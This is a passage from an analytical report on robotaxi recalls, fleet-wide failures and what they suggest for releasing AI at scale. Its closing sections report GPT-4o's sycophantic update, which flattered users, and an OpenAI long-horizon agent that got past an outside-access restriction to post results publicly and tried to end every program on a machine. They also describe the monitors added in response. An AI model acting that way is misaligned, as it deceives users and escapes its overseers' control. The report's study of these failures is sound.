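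NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other cases.

Waymo's monitoring had also detected an increase in such events, and its engineers found a cause that month. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed not to block certain vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

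The rule about not blocking buses was older than the release, and Waymo says it had never caused this behaviour before. A change to one part of the software had made another part dangerous. Bishop and Bloomfield's simple bound on the failure rate assumes that updates add no new faults, but this update added one.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the Atlanta incident. In the corrected software, staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out takes priority over making way for another vehicle.

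### Violations after the update

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film cars passing illegally, so the school district could check Waymo's driving for itself. On 20 November, three days after the update reached the last car, the district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

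Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo sent the update out gradually, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received it.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked the company whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

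Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company announced the decision three days later, saying that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 cars. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November.

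The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had recorded 23 by late January 2026. A district spokesperson said the district was exploring legal action.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one of the later violations from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

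The November update may have worked as intended here, since the car waited until a remote agent told it, wrongly, that the bus was not signalling. The mistake came from remote assistance, which the recall had not changed. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer or said how strongly the car's own sensors indicated that the lights were flashing. The sensor evidence matters because a car with good evidence of flashing lights should perhaps not move on one person's word.

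Five human drivers also passed the same bus while it was stopped that morning. But 7:55 falls within the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive, so the Waymo car would not have been there if the company had agreed.

Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin bus serving a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating these incidents together and had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

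The fault Waymo described may not explain all the earlier violations either. Atlanta's school system told Blad it had recorded nine since May 2025, but the release Waymo blames didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Blad doesn't give their dates, but any that happened in the spring or early summer must have had another cause.

### What the recall query shows

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy (17 November 2025), according to the agency's document as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the document that NHTSA is treating the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore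 can't calculate how much the update changed the rate.

The majority alone doesn't prove that the update failed, because almost a year passed between the rollout and the recall query, compared with only eight weeks between the Atlanta incident and the end of the rollout. The Austin count suggests the update helped. The district recorded 19 violations from the start of the school year to 20 November and only four more in the next nine weeks, although those weeks included the winter holidays.

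Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the November update solved most of the problem. Suppose that the violations themselves stopped at the end of March. Those after the update would then all have happened within about 15 school weeks. If they still outnumbered the violations from the eight weeks before, the weekly number had fallen by less than half. (Waymo was adding cars during this period, so the rate per car may have fallen further.)

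The other possibility is that violations continued after March without citations. A car can pass a bus illegally without anyone reporting it, and according to Waymo's filing, the first event the company traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

NHTSA wants to find out what caused the later incidents, and it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall if the fix was inadequate.

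### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Within a year its cars had entered closed lanes at least 24 times. The table combines Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with news reports on the autumn incidents.

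| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
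| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Changed the operating domain to reduce encounters with closures |
| 9 November | Three drove through coned-off sections | Stopped all freeway driving in the US |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

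CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes one of these trips, which Elliot Slade took with his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco in May. He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights and that police chased it. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides.

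Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give the zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began updating cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

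The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of US 101 in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another briefly used the shoulder while trying to get around a California Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo changed its operating domain that day to keep cars away from closures, but three more drove into closed lanes on 9 November, Infobae reported.

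The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country the following week. Waymo was still working on a software fix when it filed its new recall over closed lanes on 19 November. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

Waymo's other recall that day concerned the collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the crash happened on 8 May 2026. The car had stopped on the officer's signal but moved forward again once the officer was out of view and the intersection looked clear. Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, and the last cars received it six months after the crash.

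### Keeping cars away from the danger

Waymo reacted much faster to a flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but slowed the car instead of stopping it. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

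On the same day, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its whole fleet away from faster roads that might flood, according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It filed a recall for 3,791 cars on 6 May, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

This interim remedy reduced the risk within hours, before engineers had worked out how to make the car stop at the water's edge. As a result, Waymo loses some rides in bad weather, and the fleet collects fewer examples of floods that engineers could use to improve the software.

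A restriction of this kind works only if Waymo knows roughly where the danger will be. Forecasts give some warning of heavy rain, and the roads most likely to flood are usually the same each time. Lane closures are harder to predict because a road crew can set out cones at short notice or move them overnight. That may be why the restriction of 6 November didn't keep three cars out of closed lanes on 9 November. Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether, so it no longer needed to know where the closures were.

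School hours are even more predictable than floods, so Waymo could easily have applied the restriction that Austin's school district requested. But it would have lost about eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. Giving up freeways disrupts service less, since cars can reach many of the same places by slower roads. Waymo may also have believed that its November update was enough. By mid-January it had reason to doubt this, because its cars were still passing school buses.

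### Why the corrections did not hold

The learning loop was reasonably quick in both cases. Waymo finished updating its fleet eight weeks after the first school-bus incident it knew of, and 11 weeks after the first freeway closure. The corrections were the weak point, and the documents suggest several reasons.

First, a single kind of failure can have several causes. Bus cameras record that a car passed a bus, but the reason might be a faulty prediction about whether the car was in the way or a wrong answer from remote assistance. When Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, Waymo had linked 12 citations to the fault it corrected. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations, but others may have had causes that the update didn't address.

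The freeway incidents varied too. In April, the cars drove past signs at closed ramps. Waymo responded by improving how it tracks closures, but in May the cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then changed how the software recognises and prioritises construction zones. The Straits Times reports that Waymo has referred only to "unusual circumstances" for the autumn incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the June update failed on the same kind of scene or the cars met a new one.

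Waymo also had few examples of freeway closures to learn from. Its 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, including five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If the cars on each day met the same closure, engineers had recordings from 13 cars but only three different scenes. They can vary a scene in simulation by moving the cones or changing the light, but they may not think of the arrangement the next road crew will use.

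Because incidents are so rare, it is also hard to check on the road whether a correction worked. Between November 2025 and the May incidents, Waymo offered public freeway rides for about 27 weeks, and its cars entered closures on three days, or about once every nine weeks. If the June update had changed nothing, there would still have been about a one in five chance (e^(−14/9)) of no such day in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October. Even a summer without incidents would therefore have been weak evidence that the update worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began the update, so it must have relied mainly on other tests.

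This explanation works less well for school buses, which the cars meet often. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over about seven weeks, roughly one every four days. If that rate had continued, there would have been only about a 4% chance of two weeks without a citation. Waymo could therefore have checked whether the update worked in real driving within a few weeks, especially with the help of the district's cameras.

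The service was also new to freeways, and Waymo could learn little from its many miles on city streets about how its cars would handle cones at freeway speed. The June recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for years before cars drove on freeways often enough to reveal it. Bishop and Bloomfield's advice to treat a new mode of use as untested fits this case well.

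Another reason construction zones are difficult, according to Infobae, is that the cars rely on detailed maps that Waymo prepares in advance, and roadworks can make those maps wrong overnight. The software then has to work out the new layout from moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

Both problems involved a conflict between two sensible goals. The software was supposed to keep out of a bus's way but also stay still for it. On freeways, it had to avoid both closed lanes and hazards in the open ones. Cruise's car faced a similar conflict in 2023, when its software moved it out of traffic although it should have stayed where it was.

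Engineers can correct such a conflict by changing which goal takes priority, but going too far causes the opposite error. A car that gives cones too much weight might brake suddenly on an open freeway because of a single stray cone. The balance can also shift by accident, as it did with the September 2025 release, in which Waymo changed only how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour.

The best-supported explanation for the school bus failures is that the same violation had several causes, because the NTSB documented one that the recall did not address. The freeway failures probably came from the combination of a new operating domain and few examples. Neither explanation is certain, because the federal investigations are continuing and Waymo has not published a detailed account of the autumn incidents.

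### Waymo's defence

After filing the November recalls, Waymo told Engadget that they were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

Waymo detected the school-bus problem through its own monitoring, and twice restricted freeway driving in the spring before any regulator ordered it to. Its filings also give causes and dates in enough detail for outsiders to follow what happened. Cruise told regulators far less after its 2023 crash.

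But a recall shows only that a company has reported a fault and promised a remedy. The test of the remedy is how the cars drive afterwards, and in both cases people outside the company helped to show that the problem had continued. The Austin school district recorded further violations after Waymo had declared its fixes sufficient. In California, Waymo did not stop freeway driving completely until the DMV ordered it to, although its cars had been entering closed lanes again since the beginning of October.

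Waymo also stresses that nobody was hurt, and it reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn's closed-lane incidents. Its school-bus filing added that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people because its sensors were working normally. This is a reasonable point, but the car would have had less time and distance to avoid a child stepping out from behind the bus than if it had stayed stopped.

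There were too few incidents to show that they were nearly harmless. By the rule of three, 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision are consistent with a true collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. The real risk may be much lower, but a larger fleet would enter closed lanes more often. Waymo's cars did so 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November 2026, when the company had about 4,500 cars. If it returned to freeways with the 20,000 cars it wants by the end of 2027 and the rate per car stayed the same, there would be about 49 entries in 40 days.

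## When one fault stops or misleads many cars at once

Some failures affect a large part of a fleet within hours, whereas Waymo's cars entered closed lanes a few at a time. In a common-cause failure, one fault or event makes many cars fail at once because they share software or support staff. This happened to Tesla in October 2021, when an update made cars brake for no reason, and to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut left cars across San Francisco waiting for answers from the same small group of people.

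### Tesla's update of October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta to customers in its early-access programme. The next morning, some of them began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. The first reports probably came 6 to 15 hours after the release, though Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives no clock times. Tesla began withdrawing the update within hours of the first reports.

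The cause was a break in communication between two of the car's chips. One of them sleeps to save power while the parked car is in Sentry Mode, a security feature, or on standby for Summon, which lets the owner call the car. With the new software, the chips could lose contact as the car woke up. The video-analysis neural networks on the affected chip then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles. The car presumably braked because a negative speed indicated that a vehicle ahead was coming toward it.

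Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the rest, the company switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the original release.

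When Tesla filed the recall on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction. (It later raised the total to 11,728.) Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla put this fault into thousands of cars in about a night and removed it from nearly all of them within a week, using the same wireless channel. A badly made brake part would have reached customers over months, as the factory built cars, and each repair would have needed a workshop. But Tesla's first remedy, switching off automatic braking, left the affected owners with less protection in a real emergency until the correction arrived.

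### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some intersections, a car sent remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited until someone answered.

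In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that traffic signals began failing at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, it began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

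KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That can be enough if cars need help at different times. If each car needs help 0.5% of the time, an average of 15 cars will need it at once, and the number will rarely exceed 30 by chance. But if 800 of the cars are in a blackout and each needs help 10% of the time, an average of 80 will need it at once, which is more than 70 operators can handle even without requests from other cities.

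Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo also says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to move just over 60 cars manually.

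### How long the cars blocked the streets

Waymo has not published how long its cars blocked traffic. Its representatives declined to tell city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Part of the answer is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. KQED reports that the effects lasted into the next day.

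One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a public transport vehicle was stuck behind a Waymo for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also made it slower to answer the hotline, so it was harder for the city to get the cars moved.

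The surge in requests does not explain every blockage. A Waymo was already blocking traffic at the burning substation when the first firefighters arrived at 2:20 pm. By Waymo's account, requests did not exceed their usual level until well over two hours later.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

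Koopman told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The cars do seem to have followed their design at the dark signals. But under that design, a car that sent a request had to wait for a person to answer, and Waymo did not have enough people to answer all the cars that might send requests at once.

### Why a small fleet would not have revealed the problem

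Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. Asking a person for help at a dark intersection is sensible for one car, but it became a problem when hundreds of cars did so on the same evening.

The failure required both a large fleet and a large blackout. If Waymo had run only 50 cars, at most 50 could have been waiting at once, and other traffic could have driven around most of them. A small outage would not have revealed the problem even in a large fleet, because only the cars inside the blackout would have needed extra help.

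Waymo's fleet had already covered more than 100 million driverless miles, and more driving would have helped little unless it included more large blackouts. Even 800 cars driving through the same blackout provide experience of only one.

Waymo could have found the weakness before a blackout by estimating how many requests one would produce or by running a drill. It had also received a warning about the hotline. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

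San Francisco has since asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations.

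### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now tell its cars that an area has lost power. There, they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, the company's director of product management said in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in remote assistance requests about dark lights, which should let managers act sooner.

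At the hearing, the company described better training for hotline staff and more capacity during major incidents. It would not give its ratio of remote operators to cars or say how many people it had added for surges. Since July 2026, California law has required companies' hotlines to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks on the car's judgement. Many cars share the blackout marking, so if Waymo marks the wrong area, every car there receives the same wrong information.

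These changes deal mainly with dark traffic lights, but a fleet can stop for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

A similar failure happened in China three months after the San Francisco blackout. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Baidu reportedly had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars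 stall mid-traffic after system glitch*).

Some cars stopped on fast ring roads. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car with lorries passing on both sides, and that his calls for help from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. Police reported no injuries, although Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions some collisions.

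Police described the preliminary cause only as a "system failure". According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and their safety rules made them stop where they were. If this is right, the cars again followed a cautious rule that became dangerous when many of them applied it at once. A proposed Chinese national standard would require cars to cope on their own when communications or remote assistance fail.

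Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day and brought it back in a few outlying districts about four months later. By September it had still not published the cause or the details of its fix, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). That leaves other companies little to learn from. The stoppage still affected them, because China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports.

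### A thousand failures, apart or together

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 cars stop in a year. In one, the cars fail independently, about one every nine hours. In the other, all 1,000 stop within the same hour. Each company has 20 recovery crews, and a crew needs half an hour to clear a car.

| | 1,000 separate failures | One event that stops 1,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped cars in the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
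| Average time a car blocks the road | 30 minutes | nearly 13 hours |
| Total time cars block roads | 500 hours | 12,750 hours |
| Time without a repeat needed to check a correction | 26 hours | 3 years |

The single event blocks roads for about 25 times as long in total because the crews need 25 hours to reach every car. The real difference would probably be larger, since the crews would have to drive through the traffic jam. An ambulance can usually get around one stopped car, but 1,000 stopped cars may block its other routes too.

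When the cars fail separately, engineers also have a chance to prevent most of the harm. If the failures share one cause and engineers fix it after a month, about 83 cars will have stopped, and the other 917 failures won't happen. In the single event, all 1,000 cars stop before anyone can write a fix.

The last row of the table uses the reasoning behind the rule of three. If the correction does nothing, the first fleet should have about three more failures in 26 hours, so having none in that time is good evidence that the correction works. The second fleet has one event a year, so it would need three years without another for the same confidence.

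One advantage of a mass stoppage for learning is that nobody can miss it. It also leaves recordings from 1,000 cars, but they all come from one event, and the next stoppage may have a different cause.

Annual failure rates do not show this difference because both fleets have the same rate per mile. The margins of error for Waymo's crash rates are calculated as if crashes happen independently, so they do not account for one fault causing many crashes on the same day.

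### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small part of its fleet, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. A rollback returns cars to an earlier version that worked. Tesla used a form of both in October 2021. It had given the new software only to early-access customers and could restore an earlier version.

Tesla limited the harm by sending the October 2021 update to a small number of cars. In February 2023, it had to recall 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving over another fault. If the 2021 update had gone to that many cars, the same rate of complaints would have produced about 1,200 reports instead of 39, and there would have been far more unnecessary braking in traffic.

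The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 28% for a group of 100.

Rarer faults can pass through a staged rollout unnoticed. The software release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses led to roughly one citation every four days. If Waymo had first given the release to 5% of its cars, it could have expected about one citation every 80 days. Few companies would hold back an update for that long, and waiting would also delay any safety fixes in it.

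Waymo sends out at least some updates gradually, as it did with the school-bus correction, and it reviews safety-relevant software before release. In its account of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo describes "fleet-wide updates" but doesn't say whether cars received them in stages or how it would reverse them.

Neither method would have prevented that blackout from stopping cars. A test group of 40 cars would not have overloaded remote assistance, and an earlier version of the software would not have helped because the confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment. To guard against failures that appear only when many cars need help at once, a company has to test its staff and systems under a simulated surge or take cars off the road before a real one. Waymo did the latter in November 2026, when it paused rides across the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, according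 to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

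## What the driving record predicts for AI released at scale

An AI developer can release a new version of its software to hundreds of millions of people within a day or two and withdraw it almost as fast. No robotaxi company can do either on that scale. People who cite self-driving cars as a precedent for AI disagree about whether this speed makes AI easier to correct or mainly spreads its faults further.

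### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the general argument. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers would then learn little about it from weaker systems, and the safest course was to treat each of those systems with great caution. OpenAI therefore held back its language model GPT-2 at first, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each similar enough to the next that developers can learn from its failures. On this view, holding a model back has a safety drawback, because the developer then meets the same problems later in a more powerful system.

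OpenAI cites autonomous vehicles in that post as an example of a field that uses several layers of safeguards, not as proof that release makes a technology safe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software could be used in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero needed only hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They expect similar safety limits to slow it wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, so that most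 failures happen while the system still has little responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unsafe companies lose out to safer ones. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, and that regulation played a "small but helpful role".

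Four companies are a small sample to generalise from, and the fourth, Tesla, had more robotaxis registered in Texas than Waymo by November 2026. The Cruise case also suggests a larger role for regulators, because California took the company's cars off the road with little involvement from customers.

AI developers do have an advantage in volume of use, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't stress. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in 10 million conversations would appear 50 times a week. At Waymo's pace in March 2026, a fault that appeared once in 10 million miles would appear about once every two and a half weeks. Since the residual failure rate falls only as a system accumulates use, developers could in principle find and fix a chatbot's rare faults far sooner than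 those of a fleet of cars.

Some critics accept most of this but object to how OpenAI applies it. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its own history in the post. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The dispute is about the burden of proof. Cruise's managers kept their cars driving in October 2023 because they saw too little evidence for a shutdown, whereas Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars are safe before they return to freeways.

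### Cummings's warning

In 2023, former NHTSA adviser Mary "Missy" Cummings drew a warning from the self-driving industry in her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from past examples, and that neither can detect when it has too little information to guess well.

Her second argument is that automation moves human error from drivers to programmers instead of removing it. A programmer's mistake comes at the start of the chain of events that leads to a crash, and it stays hidden until the right conditions occur. She adds that models go out of date. When Cruise's car ran into an articulated bus in March 2023, its lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that data in favour of a prediction based on an ordinary bus. A fleet that moves to a city with different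 buses could have the same problem even if its code stays the same.

Later events support Cummings's warning about stoppages better than her claim about rear-end collisions. She described 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations centre and jammed traffic, and she warned that such stoppages were a problem of the whole system. The San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage were larger versions of the same problem. She also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo has since reported about half as many rear-end collisions with injuries as its human benchmark, so hidden software errors have not cancelled out the benefit of removing the driver, at least at Waymo.

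Cummings wants regulators to define where an AI system may operate and to issue permits accordingly, rather than ban or pause the technology. This amounts to giving other AI systems an operating domain, as is done for self-driving cars.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI went through the whole learning loop in public in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened in enough detail that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

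Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and most users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the fault raised the score OpenAI was using to detect faults. A robotaxi company would have the same problem if it judged updates by passengers' ratings and passengers liked cars that drove a little too fast.

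Within days of the release, users reported that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended about five days after the first release, whereas Waymo took eight weeks to finish correcting its cars after the school-bus incident in Atlanta.

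The cause also resembled that of Waymo's school-bus fault, in which a change upset a balance between goals elsewhere in the software. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

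But OpenAI had reversed the update, which was easier than correcting it and did not show that the company could train a new version on users' ratings without making it flatter them. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let such problems block a launch even when the scores look good.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

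Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that the public found in a weekend what the tests had missed. But the expert testers had noticed something before the release, and OpenAI could have learned much of the same lesson by delaying it and asking them what felt wrong.

### A long-running agent, paused and restored

The second case happened inside OpenAI, which had built an AI agent to work alone for very long periods. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions. OpenAI had used this one to disprove a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the agent did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what followed.

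Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for another way. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model got past a restriction on outside access and submitted its results publicly.

OpenAI identified two weaknesses behind such incidents. Its safety checks judged one action at a time, although a series of acceptable actions can lead to an unacceptable result. Its models also became worse at retaining instructions over long tasks. The company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session to ask the user to review it.

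To check the correction, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the agent tried to end every program it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but calling the attempt minor is a little like calling a Waymo's entry into a closed lane minor because the car hit nobody.

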